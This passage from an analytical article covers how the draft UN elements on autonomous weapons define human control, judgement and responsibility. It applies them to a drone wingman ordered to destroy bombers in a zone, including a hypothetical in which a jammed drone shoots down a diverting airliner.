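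The drone's users would then have to follow humanitarian law, review the drone as their treaty obligations required and exercise judgement about the effects they anticipated. In September, the chair told states that the elements also require people to be able to understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances (United Nations). Commanders using a wingman should therefore at least know its error rates, including in bad weather and under jamming. The elements also cover responsibility. Stop Killer Robots (2026) welcomed a clause in the March draft under which people cannot transfer responsibility to machines, but doubted that accountability could mean much without meaningful human control.

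Live approval from an aircraft or the ground could easily meet these requirements. The order to destroy any bomber in a zone for 20 minutes probably could too. Canada understood that people could exercise human control directly or indirectly, before or during an attack, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that the final text requires approval of each target.

The text also does not appear to require a working link at the moment of attack. Türkiye said that the references to control and judgement should not mean "constant direct human control" at every phase. Singapore had insisted that the law concerns effects people *anticipate*, because nobody can predict an attack perfectly.

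Suppose a commander checks the air traffic at noon, finds only military aircraft and gives the bomber order. Jamming cuts the link at 12:05. At 12:15 an airliner with engine trouble diverts into the zone, and the drone shoots it down. The commander had made a judgement, set limits and anticipated no civilian deaths, so the attack might well comply with the text. That would depend on whether the commander should have expected that an airliner could divert, and on how often the software had mistaken airliners for bombers in tests.
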